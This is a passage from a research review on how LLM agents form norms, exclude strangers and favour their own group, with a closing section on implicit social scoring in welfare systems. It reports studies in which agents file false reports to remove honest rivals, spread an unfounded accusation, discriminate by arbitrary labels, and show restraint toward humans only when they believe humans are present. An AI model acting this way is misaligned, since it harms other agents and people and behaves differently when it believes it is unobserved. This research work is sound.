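LLM agents can explain themselves to strangers in ordinary language, which should make private codes less of an obstacle. But recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how they treat strangers. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways to sustain cooperation, found that models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, 11 of 15 models gave established group members about 9 points out of 10 and newcomers about 1. The models had already exchanged points with the established members for ten rounds, so a newcomer may do worst when it competes with partners that have returned favours. *CoopEval* found that contracts and neutral mediators were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. Neither requires a track record,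 so both might help newcomers.

### Enforcement as a weapon against rivals

If agents can have others removed for breaking a norm, they can also try to remove competitors that have done nothing wrong. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this in three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services, or fished a shared lake. Each simulation had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report one another. Half of the agents were fine-tuned on good advice and secure code, and the other half on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

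At first, one report was enough to remove an agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against rivals, although nobody had trained or told agents to misuse reports. Agents that had followed the norms were removed nearly as fast as those that had broken them.

In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt argue that the agents were acting strategically, because a marketer benefits from the removal of any competitor, while a fishing agent benefits most from the removal of those that overfish. This explanation is plausible for the fine-tuned agents, but in other runs, where the researchers instead prompted half of the agents to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishing population within three rounds.

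Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. In the table, a score of 1 means a mechanism is no better than removing agents at random, and a higher score means it separates offenders from compliant agents better. The three middle columns are for the fine-tuned agents. The last column gives the lowest score across twelve settings, which include three kinds of prompted agents.

| Mechanism | Effect of a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest |
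|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Removes the target if a small language model confirms the breach | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | Same as Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Counts for more if the reporter has been reliable, and leads to a check once enough weight builds up | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
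| EscRepVote | Same as RepVote, but each false report costs the reporter more than the last | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did well against agents that filed many false reports, but it also removed honest agents for a single mistake. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It only reduces the weight of that agent's later reports. A reporter's reliability is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + p),

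where v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed and p is its penalty for false ones. In RepVote, each false report adds 1 to p. In EscRepVote, the first adds k, the second 2k, the third 3k, and so on.

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. Suppose k is 3 and an agent has filed four true reports and four false ones. In RepVote its reliability is 6/11, or 0.55, so two of its reports trigger a check. If it keeps filing true and false reports in equal numbers, its reliability stays near 0.5. In EscRepVote the same record gives a reliability of 6/37, or 0.16, so it takes five reports to trigger a check, and the agent's reliability keeps falling towards zero if it continues the same mix.

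EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which makes it the safest choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect. But it still permanently removed some compliant agents. It also depends on a checker that can compare behaviour with a written norm. An emergent norm isn't written down, so a checker would have to infer it from what most agents do, and might then confirm reports against agents that are merely unusual.

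### Who loses partners through gossip

Gossip can lead agents to exclude an agent they have never dealt with, based on another agent's experience. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 agents RepuNet, a system that let them rate one another, gossip, and choose which partners to keep. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated in 93% of choices by the end, compared with 9% without the system. Removing only gossip lowered the figure to 90%, while removing only the ratings lowered it to 46%, so direct experience mattered much more than gossip.

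In RepuNet, cooperative agents formed clusters and dropped partners with low ratings. About 90% of gossip in one scenario was positive, but praise could only protect an agent's existing partnerships, because a listener could end a partnership over gossip and could not start one with an agent it had never met. The evidence that low-rated agents became isolated comes from snapshots of single runs, which don't show whether those agents later regained partners.

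In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested gossip among agents that had no other reason to cooperate. One agent in each pair could help the other at a loss to itself, and no pair met twice. The recipient then commented publicly on how the other had behaved. Agents on all four reasoning models never helped without these comments, but helped in 69% to 100% of cases with them, depending on the model. When the researchers added an agent that never helped anyone, the others gradually stopped helping it.

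False gossip did less harm than one might expect. Two agents that refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest usually earned less than the others, which compared the gossip with their own experience. But this result concerns average earnings, which can hide an honest agent that lost its partners to a false accusation. Zhu and colleagues warn that such systems could unfairly ostracise individuals. They also found that cooperation fell sharply when agents could post only a 1 or a 0 and had no agreed meaning for either. An agent that misread the code could therefore damage a partner's reputation while trying to praise that partner.

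Agents without relevant experience of their own have nothing to check gossip against. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers misled an agent into emailing its whole mailing list an unfounded accusation about a person. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that where information spreads only by gossip, no authority can confirm or withdraw a false statement.

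Even honest gossip can mislead agents. Those with partial views can converge on an inaccurate assessment, as Wu and Silva (2026) note in *Gossip Agents*. Wu and Silva's reinforcement-learning agents harvested a shared resource more peacefully and sustainably when reputations spread. In earlier work with the same game, agents preserved the resource by temporarily removing rivals from play. An operator who looked only at the state of the resource could mistake that exclusion for restraint.

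### Can an excluded agent recover?

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how LLM agents treat a partner that has made mistakes. In a survival game, three agents on the same model worked with a scripted partner, and each could pay a coin to check a teammate's work. Teams on Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game when they had no memory of earlier games and 1.3 when they remembered a partner that had always been right. When the partner had failed once, in the first game, they averaged 2.1 checks over the following games. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2.6, 0.6 and 2.8, so after one early mistake its teams checked about as often as those with no memory.

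The timing of mistakes mattered as well as their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents aimed 57% of their checks at a partner that had failed twice in a row, but only 24% at one whose two failures were far apart. A brief technical fault that causes several errors close together could therefore hurt an agent's standing more than occasional errors over a long period. The agents in this game could only check their partner, not drop it. Recovery would probably be slower where agents can drop partners, because an agent that loses its partners has fewer chances to prove itself.

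Recovery from deliberate harm was rarer. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, two agents targeted a member of their own group for five rounds. They then apologised, returned the points they had taken, or received a public reprimand from the rest of the group. All three responses improved the victim's view of its group, but victims on the stronger models still gave the offenders about 0 points out of 10. Agents forgave more easily in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), a simulation without language models, where they chose a once-treacherous partner 53% to 68% of the time after it had reformed.

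Recovery also depends on the rule for assigning reputations. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes a rule called shunning, under which an agent earns a good reputation only by helping an agent that already has one. An agent that meets a partner in bad standing then gets a bad reputation whether it helps or refuses. Suppose everyone helps partners in good standing, refuses the rest, and can see everyone's reputation, but 2% of new reputations are wrong. If g is the share of agents in good standing, the share after the next round is

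0.98g + 0.02(1 − g).

The share of agents in good standing settles at one half, whatever its starting value. At any time, half of the agents would therefore be in bad standing, although none had broken the rule. Under a rule that also counted refusing to help agents in bad standing as good behavior, 98% would be in good standing.

In groups of more than two, some rules can leave an agent with no way to regain good standing. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that decide whether to contribute to a common pool. The 128 most robust rules for three-agent groups all tell an agent in good standing to contribute if both partners are in good standing and to refuse if exactly one is not. Refusing protects contributors, but it also deprives the partner in good standing. Under 12 of these rules, an agent in bad standing that meets two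 others in bad standing stays that way whatever it does. If too many agents lose good standing, a population following such a rule can get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing and almost nobody contributing.

An agent with a bad record can also return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models this choice and finds that the agent loses both its score and the length of its record. If other agents know that cheats change their names, they have reason to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

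### When exclusion is wrongful

Four cases show why failure to conform is not enough to justify exclusion.

Suppose the price-raising sellers in Huang and colleagues' experiment refused to deal with a new seller that charged less. The newcomer would be breaking a norm that harms buyers, so excluding it would help that harm continue. A system that only counts breaches would still record the newcomer as the offender. *PAVE*, which is about legitimate violations, notes that earlier research treated rule-breaking as an outcome or a signal to classify, rather than as the central process in an agent's deliberation.

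Another agent may be unable to comply. Suppose the booking agents expect replies within a second, and one agent has a slow connection. If the others lose only a few seconds a day waiting, they have little reason to exclude it. If each late reply leaves a machine idle for an hour, they have a good reason to exclude it, but the institute could still give the slow agent's team a fixed weekly slot. The agent's owner also needs an explanation in order to know that the connection needs fixing.

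A third agent could comply only by failing its user. Suppose one team's experiment is ruined if anyone interrupts it, so its agent asks for six-hour blocks while the other agents book one hour at a time. A greedy agent would make the same request. A reputation score based only on booking length would be the same for both, so the other agents need to know the reason for the request.

An agent that deletes other teams' jobs should lose access even if it follows every booking norm. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) found that a few extremist agents were associated with large shifts in a group, although the size of the shifts varied with the model, the number of extremists and the setting. Waiting for certainty before removing a harmful agent could therefore allow serious harm.

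These cases differ in how much harm the agent would do if it took part, and conformity is only a rough guide to that. This suggests that exclusion is wrongful if it harms people more than admitting the agent would, once the operator has made any reasonable adjustments. By this criterion, it is wrong to exclude the cheaper seller, and wrong to exclude the six-hour agent unless the harm its long bookings do to other teams is greater than the harm of a ruined experiment. Excluding the agent that deletes jobs is acceptable. For the slow agent, the answer depends on how much harm waiting and the alternatives would each do. Exclusion can also become wrongful later, for example if the others still refuse to deal with the slow agent after its connection improves.

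The criterion judges the result, so failed coordination can count as a wrong even though it involves no decision to exclude anyone. This may seem odd, but calling the result a wrong does not mean that someone is to blame. An operator that does not know about the problem may be blameless, but one that knows and could easily add a translator is at fault.

Owners may also object that they are free to choose their partners. A team that declines to swap slots with a slow agent does nothing wrong, but if every team declines, the agent gets no machine time. The duty to provide an alternative therefore falls more naturally on the operator of the shared machines than on any single team.

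The criterion can also allow harmless agents to be excluded. Suppose 20 agents behave oddly and one of them is dangerous, but nobody knows which. The dangerous one would cause the loss of 1,000 hours of work, and a harmless agent's team would lose 20 hours if it were excluded. Excluding all 20 would save 1,000 hours while the harmless agents' teams lost 380, so the criterion seems to allow it, although 19 agents have done nothing wrong. But if a check can find the dangerous agent during a two-hour suspension, the teams would lose only 40 hours if all 20 were suspended, and permanently excluding the harmless agents would be wrongful.

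Exceptions make norms less predictable and invite false claims. If agents with urgent experiments can have six-hour blocks, other agents have a reason to say that theirs are urgent too, just as Ye and Steinhardt's agents had a reason to file false reports. Exceptions are therefore easiest to defend when someone can check the claim, for example by looking at the team's experimental plan.

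## Discrimination by group membership

Norm-based discrimination is worse treatment of an agent because of its group, sustained by a shared rule or pattern. Unlike exclusion, it does not depend on the agent's behaviour. Suppose the institute's booking agents run in two buildings, North and South, and each agent's name starts with a code for its building. The population has a discriminatory norm if North agents refuse to swap slots with any South agent, including those that have never missed a booking, and each does so because the others do. If they refused only South agents that had missed bookings, they would be responding to conduct.

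The same pattern could come from a bias each agent had before it interacted with the others. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) asked 77 language models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". The models showed social identity biases similar to those of people, even though they did not interact with one another and so could not have formed a norm.

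A single agent can also learn a bias from its own experience. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models allocating tasks among artificial groups developed biases about them, even though the groups did not differ. Newer and larger models were less fair. The likely cause is too little exploration, since rewarding exploration reliably reduced the problem. Suppose a scheduler tries one agent from each of two buildings, and each agent has a 70% chance of finishing on time. There is a 42% chance that one succeeds and the other fails. If the scheduler then uses only the successful agent's building, it will never learn that the other is just as good. This bias is new, but it is not a norm, because only one agent makes the decisions.

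### The minimal-group design

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted people into two groups by trivial criteria, such as their taste in abstract painters, and asked them to divide rewards between members of the groups. People favoured their own group although they had nothing to gain. Researchers now use this minimal-group design with LLM agents. Group labels such as Blue and Gold carry no information about ability or past conduct, so an agent that treats the groups differently cannot be responding to a real difference between them.

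Yujiao Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* is the most detailed of these studies. It covers fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, in about 4,400 small societies. In the main experiments, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, and each society went through two stages:

1. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It kept a log of what it gave and received, and of which group everyone belonged to.
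2. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions about two candidates, with no memory of its other decisions. Chen showed or hid the log and the labels to see what each contributed.

Favouritism is the points an agent gives the candidate from its own group minus the points it gives the other candidate, so the maximum is 10. The label effect is the favouritism an agent shows when it sees the labels but has no log. The history effect is the additional favouritism it shows when it also sees the log.

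### Why a bare label looks powerful

Chen used two versions of the task. In the costless version, Chen required the agent to give away all ten points and told it in the prompt that it would receive nothing either way. In the costly version, the agent could keep points for itself. The table shows the results for some of the models.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
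|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. Their median label effect fell from more than 6 points to about 2 when giving had a cost. The history effect reached about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models when giving had a cost. It looked small when giving was free because labels alone had pushed many models close to the maximum. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, gave almost all its points to its own group based on the label alone, which left little room for history to increase the effect.

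Removing the sentence about receiving nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to 25%, and letting agents keep points for themselves cut it to zero. Chen concludes that having no points of its own at stake encourages a model to act out its group membership.

However, part of the fall in the label effect comes from measuring favouritism in points instead of shares. When agents in the wording test could keep points, they kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. That implies a split of roughly 4.3 to 1.7, so their own group still received about 72% of what they gave away. GPT-4.1 mini's label effect of 6.2 in the costless version corresponds to about 81%. Measuring in points also inflates the history effect, because agents with a log had more points to give. On nearly all models, they kept at most 2.8 points, while agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7.

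### What agents learn from their group

The agents favoured their own group even when generosity could not explain it. After the ten rounds, Chen introduced two newcomers, one with each label, that no agent had dealt with before. GPT-4.1 mini agents with a log favoured the newcomer from their own group by about 3.5 points more than agents without one, and 13 of the 15 OpenAI models showed a similar effect. The agents had seen how a few individuals behaved and treated others with the same label accordingly. A South agent could face the same disadvantage on its first day.

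The history effect grew with the number of rounds, although for GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to its maximum after two. Among GPT-4.1 mini agents, the effect was also smaller in larger groups, falling from 5.8 points in groups of three to 4.3 in groups of nine.

To find out what the agents learned from their logs, Chen replaced the real logs with four kinds of invented ones. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split points evenly. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the outside candidate had been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly version, with labels hidden. Negative figures mean the agent favoured the outsider.

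| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

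Favouritism nearly vanished in every model when the log showed even splits, and it reversed in every model when the agent's own group favoured the other side. The last column shows when an individual's record outweighs its group membership. The 11 stronger OpenAI models preferred the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Visible labels could reverse this preference for the outsider in mid-sized models. GPT-4.1 preferred the outsider by 1.6 points with labels hidden, but the insider by 0.5 points with labels visible. A South agent with a perfect record might therefore do better if its name did not reveal its building.

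### Newer models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism after live play. Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. The tests with invented logs show that favouritism depends on what the agents see, so the live-play results don't establish that the problem is disappearing as models improve.

Astra showed 5.6 points of favouritism after reading a log in which each group favoured itself. Favouritism was 5.0 points when the log contained only the other agents' decisions and 0.2 points when it contained only Astra's own past decisions. Astra agents had started every live game with an even split, so they never saw any other split. Fairness in these societies was a norm that sustained itself but depended on the agents' first decisions. Astra agents might copy favouritism if they joined a population whose members already favoured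 their own groups, although Chen reports no test of such mixtures.

Sonnet 5.5 behaved like Astra. Unlike them, Opus 5.5 followed its group's example when the group was generous to outsiders, but hardly at all when the group favoured itself. This is the most reassuring result in the study, but it comes from only eight societies per test.

### Betrayal, scandal and repair

In Chen's test, two members of an agent's own group betrayed it and the other members went along. On 12 of 15 models, the victim then gave much less to members who had not targeted it. Most victims kept eight or nine of their ten points rather than switching their support to the other group. When a neutral third group existed and victims could leave their own group by giving up 3 points, at least 92% did so on 14 of 15 models.

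The victims' treatment of the group could still recover, and for 14 of the 15 models a public reprimand from the rest of the group worked best. For GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the group at the end of the test was 2.3 if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points, and 9.3 after a reprimand. Chen argues that conformity predicts this order, because a reprimand shows what the group accepts, while an apology comes only from the offenders. Chen tested each remedy on separate societies, so this comparison is less reliable than those within a single society.

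When a log showed one member cheating, on 14 of 15 models the others gave that member nothing, but on 14 of 15 their favouritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than one point. The agents seem to infer a norm from repeated behaviour but hold a single act against the individual.

### When the other group is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents treat people as outsiders. They put 64 GPT-4o mini agents into groups and asked each to choose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Option 7 was neutral, and lower numbers favoured the agent's own group. In the harshest of three payoff tables, option 7 gave both recipients 0, while option 5 gave the agent's fellow member 4 and the outsider −5. The average choice was about 6.7 when both recipients came from the same group and 4.7 when they came from different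 groups, so the agents were willing to take more points from the outsider than they gave to their fellow member.

When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the average returned to 6.7 and the favouritism disappeared in all three tables. It came back when they planted in the agents the false belief that no real people were taking part. Wang and colleagues infer that models have learned a norm of restraint towards humans that applies only when they think a human is present.

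The evidence comes from one small model and a task in which the agents lost nothing by favouring their own group. Their profiles also described them as pupils at the same school, and one agent explained its choice as support for a "classmate", so it is unclear how far they saw their own group as a group of AIs.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) distinguished more clearly between favouring AIs and discounting people. They took questions that a model had answered correctly by itself and showed it seven scripted participants all giving the same wrong answer. Across 12 open-weight models, the model adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when they were labelled "AI assistants" and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. The difference between the human and unlabelled conditions was not statistically significant. The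 models therefore gave extra weight to other AIs without clearly discounting people. Soffer and colleagues caution that models may assume unlabelled participants are human, which would explain why the human label made so little difference.

### How other studies define a group

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, gave 20 agents the label Kappa or Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent chose how to treat a random partner, for example with a compliment, a criticism or a neutral reply. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1. With labels hidden, agents on all six models trusted both groups equally. With labels visible, their trust in their own group ended up 0.014 to 0.100 higher than their trust in the other group. The gap arose because agents complimented or cooperated with their own group more often and gave outsiders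 more neutral replies. Criticism and gossip did not increase, so an auditor who counted only hostile acts would have missed the bias.

Lee warns that such small differences compound over time. The experiment is weak evidence of that, because 500 turns among 20 agents give each agent only about 25 actions, or 1.3 per partner. Even the largest gap in trust is smaller than the 0.15 that a single compliment adds, so the result resembles a label effect among near strangers more than an established norm. In another version, each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in total in every ten of its turns. The average bias fell on all six models, which fits Chen's finding that labels matter less when doing a favour means giving something up.

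Lee's labels were meaningless, so any difference in treatment was unwarranted, but in a working system a label might mark a real speciality. For example, if only the South agents have access to medical data, sending them the medical jobs is not discrimination.

The table compares the designs of four studies.

| Study | What defines the groups | What agents know before deciding | Is favouritism costly to the agent? |
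|---|---|---|---|
| *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* | Arbitrary labels | Ten rounds of real or invented behaviour, or nothing | In one of two versions |
| Wang and colleagues | Arbitrary labels, or agents and humans | Their notes on earlier decisions | No |
| Lee | Arbitrary labels | Trust scores and a summary of past meetings | No, but one version limits favours |
| Soffer and colleagues | Arbitrary labels, AI or human, or model family | Seven scripted answers | No |

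A second study by Lee, which Chen describes, sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had them make a single decision in which they had nothing to lose, without meeting anyone. Chen's results suggest that this setup exaggerates the effect of group labels.

Groups can form without explicit labels. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), an agent's group consists of agents with similar personas, the character descriptions in their prompts. Soffer and colleagues report that agents in that study adopted wrong answers more often from sources similar to themselves. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses model family names as the group cue, and systems that mix models often display these names anyway. An operator could therefore create groups unintentionally by listing which model each agent runs on.

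### From biased agents to a divided population

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana et al., 2026) models how bias in individual agents can divide a population. In its simulations, 100 agents exchange yes-or-no opinions. Each agent comes to trust those it agrees with, learns from those it trusts, and moves away from the opinions of those it distrusts. A biased agent also adds an amount b to its perceived agreement with members of its own group and subtracts b for outsiders.

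If b = 0.5 and the agent disagrees slightly with a fellow member (−0.3), it perceives an agreement of 0.2 and its trust grows. If it agrees slightly with an outsider (0.3), it perceives −0.2 and its trust falls.

Without any biased agents, the population split into two hostile camps that were unrelated to the group labels. When enough agents were biased towards their own group, agents came to trust those who shared their label more than those who didn't. This could happen even if the two groups did not differ in their opinions. With b = 1 and half of the agents biased, opinions remained almost unrelated to group after a million exchanges per pair, but agents still trusted their own group more.

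This model needs some bias at the start, unlike Axtell and colleagues' bargaining model, where classes could arise from meaningless tags alone. The outcome depends on both an agent's b and how many other agents share the bias, but a test of a single agent could measure only its b. Caticha and colleagues checked the learning rules against a language model, whose opinions moved in the predicted direction in 95% of measurements and whose trust did so in 86%. Those checks did not involve groups, so the divided populations remain a theoretical result.

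### Conformity or identity?

Chen concludes that LLM agents show favouritism because they conform to what they have seen their group do, not because they have a sense of identity. The strongest evidence is that agents favoured outsiders when the log showed fellow members doing so, which an agent with a fixed loyalty to its own group would not do. This reversal also answers the objection that agents merely repeat what they have read about minimal groups, which is a real concern because models often recognised experiments in the audit of LLM-society studies. An agent acting out the textbook result would favour its own group whatever the log showed.

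Reciprocity is another possible explanation. The invented logs named the candidates, so agents may have been repaying individuals. One of Chen's controls supports this, because with labels hidden, giving the candidates new names reduced favouritism after live play to about zero on 14 of 15 models. But repaying individuals cannot explain why agents favour newcomers who share their label. It also fits poorly with the behaviour of agents that changed groups. On 14 of 15 models, these agents favoured strangers from their new group over strangers from their old one, although many of the agents had been treated well in the old group. They seem to have learned the rule that members favour their own group and applied it to whichever group they were in.

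Conformity and identity are harder to separate, because identity can affect whom an agent copies. Soffer and colleagues also ran their test with the labels Blue and Green, which had no history. Models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from their own colour and 4.2% when it came from the other, compared with 13.3% without labels. A correct answer from an outsider could even increase errors. Averaged over all three kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time when it was unanimous, but 21.4% when one outsider gave the right answer.

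Asking the models to reason first removed most of these effects. With the colour labels, the figures became 8.0% for their own group and 4.8% for the other, against 6.7% without labels. The models were also smaller and mostly older than Chen's. Still, the results suggest that a label can influence whose behaviour an agent follows. Chen's experiments rule out unconditional loyalty as the main cause, but not this weaker role for identity. A clearer test would show an agent two groups with different norms and check whether it followed its own group's norm.

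The results also depend on the prompt's wording, which Chen tested with four versions. When the prompt was written in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.8 points to −0.1 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.5 to 0.6 on GPT-4o. It stayed above 2 points in all four versions only on the nine stronger models, and Chen makes the full claim only for those. The costless label effect also varied with wording, typically by 3 to 5 points, and replacing "group" with "team" raised it to the maximum on two models. A developer who found no favouritism under one prompt could therefore introduce it by rewriting the instructions.

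## From agents to people: can shared assessments become a social ranking?

When agents assess people, the way they treat one another's verdicts can affect who gets a benefit, a loan or a job. Darius and colleagues build their welfare scenario on this possibility. In it, public authorities use agents to check claims, pay benefits and look for fraud, and citizens have agents that apply on their behalf. The argument has six steps:

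1. An authority's agent flags an applicant as high risk, partly because of details, such as a postcode, that stand in for ethnicity or another protected trait.
2. The flag passes to other authorities without the data and reasoning behind it.
3. Their agents treat it as a fact about the applicant, like age or address.
4. Agents built in similar ways reach similar verdicts, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation.
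5. The applicant cannot trace the flag or challenge it.
6. The flag follows the applicant from one service to the next, which creates a ranking of citizens that nobody designed.

Darius and colleagues call the result implicit social scoring. They don't claim it will happen, and in December 2025 they knew of no multi-agent systems in social welfare. Their evidence comes from simpler automated systems, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a Royal Commission called a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Their main case is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud.

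### What the SyRI record shows

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to link files from different public bodies and look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind it had no binding effect because it violated the right to respect for private life.

According to the judgment, a SyRI project began when bodies such as a city council and the tax authority asked a minister to run it. A processor replaced names with codes and compared the files with a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign. Anyone who scored above a cut-off was a potential hit. Staff at the labour inspectorate then examined the decoded data and decided whom to report as worth investigating.

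The government described SyRI's model as a simple decision tree that did not learn. The court could not verify this because the government kept the model secret, but it accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time. Because SyRI was not a population of learning agents, the case can show how institutions handle a flag but not how interacting agents would handle one.

The scenario begins with proxy discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral detail disadvantages a protected group because the detail correlates with membership in that group. Suppose 60% of an ethnic minority live in one district, compared with 10% of everyone else. If a model flags 20% of that district's residents and 5% of people elsewhere, it flags 14% of the minority and 6.5% of everyone else, even though it has no data on ethnicity.

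Darius and colleagues write that living in a particular neighbourhood was enough to raise a person's SyRI score. The judgment does not establish this, because the court never saw the warning signs or their weights. The court found a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, such as bias about immigration background, and could not assess whether the safeguards dealt with that risk, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government did confirm that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", so people there were more exposed to flags however the model treated their addresses.

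That choice can also create misleading evidence. Suppose 5% of households break the rules in each of two districts, and officials check 1,000 households in one and 100 in the other. They will find about 50 cases in the first and 5 in the second. If they go by the number of cases, they will send more inspectors to the first district. Comparing rates would prevent this mistake, but only if officials check some households in both districts. SyRI allowed such feedback, because participating bodies had to report the outcome of each flag and the inspectorate could use those reports to adjust the model. However, the court knew of only five projects under the SyRI law, which left little opportunity for a feedback loop to develop.

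There is less evidence that flags lose their context. By law, a SyRI risk report included the analysis behind it. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) also describes how the responsible agency received the score together with the person's data, then investigated through desk research, a home visit or a hearing. Reports went only to bodies in the project and, on request, to prosecutors and the police. Nobody could use them for more than two years.

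An agent might still use only a field marked "high risk" when the full file is attached, because reading one field takes less work. The AI Village agents did something similar when they kept an accusation in their notes but not the explanation that refuted it. SyRI shows that legislators can require a flag to come with the reasons for it, but not that the recipient will use them.

### How a cascade differs from a norm

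Darius and colleagues compare the spread of a flag to an information cascade, in which agents follow earlier verdicts instead of their own evidence because those verdicts seem more informative. Suppose agencies judge an applicant one after another, and either verdict is equally likely to be right before any evidence is considered. Each agency has its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

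If the first two agencies decide "high risk", the third should agree even if its own evidence favours the applicant, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agency is in the same position, so a hundred matching verdicts may rest on only two pieces of evidence. If agencies follow their own evidence whenever the information is evenly balanced, the sequence settles on the wrong verdict about 16% of the time. If 25 agencies shared their evidence and went with the majority of it, they would be wrong about 2% of the time. So losing the context of a flag matters even if every agency reasons well.

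An agent in a cascade is trying to be right and gains nothing from agreement itself, whereas an agent that breaks a norm usually does worse for it. This can make norms harder to correct. A thorough audit that clears the applicant can end a cascade, because it rests on little evidence. Under a norm, every agency could read the same audit and still treat the applicant as high risk because the others do.

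The scenario needs a norm because a cascade concerns one applicant, while a lasting ranking requires a rule that agents apply to everyone, such as "a flag from another agency counts against the applicant". A cascade would also be too fragile to produce the ranking that Darius and colleagues expect, which persists despite contrary evidence, with agents dismissing eligible "high-risk" applicants as noise.

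They suggest that such a norm could form through what authorities reward. Refusing a flagged applicant saves money, internal audits favour consistency with earlier outputs, and overworked supervisors tend to trust the agents. Suppose an agent earns c points for a correct verdict and a points for matching the other agencies, all of which have rated an applicant "high risk". Its own evidence makes it 90% sure that the applicant is honest. Its expected score is 0.9c if it clears the applicant and 0.1c + a if it agrees with the others, so agreeing scores higher if a is greater than 0.8c.

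The outcome therefore depends on how heavily authorities reward agreement compared with accuracy. They may reward agreement more than they intend to, because they can always see whether two agencies agree but may never learn that an applicant they refused was honest. If an authority can score only half of the correct verdicts, c is effectively halved, and a weaker reward for agreement can sustain the norm.

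Darius and colleagues report no experiment in which agents develop such a norm about people. The conformity experiments show that LLM agents often side with a majority that gives no reasons, but the agents in them had no evidence about a real case and were not rewarded for being right. The step from a shared flag to a shared norm is therefore the least supported part of the scenario.

### When agreement is not confirmation

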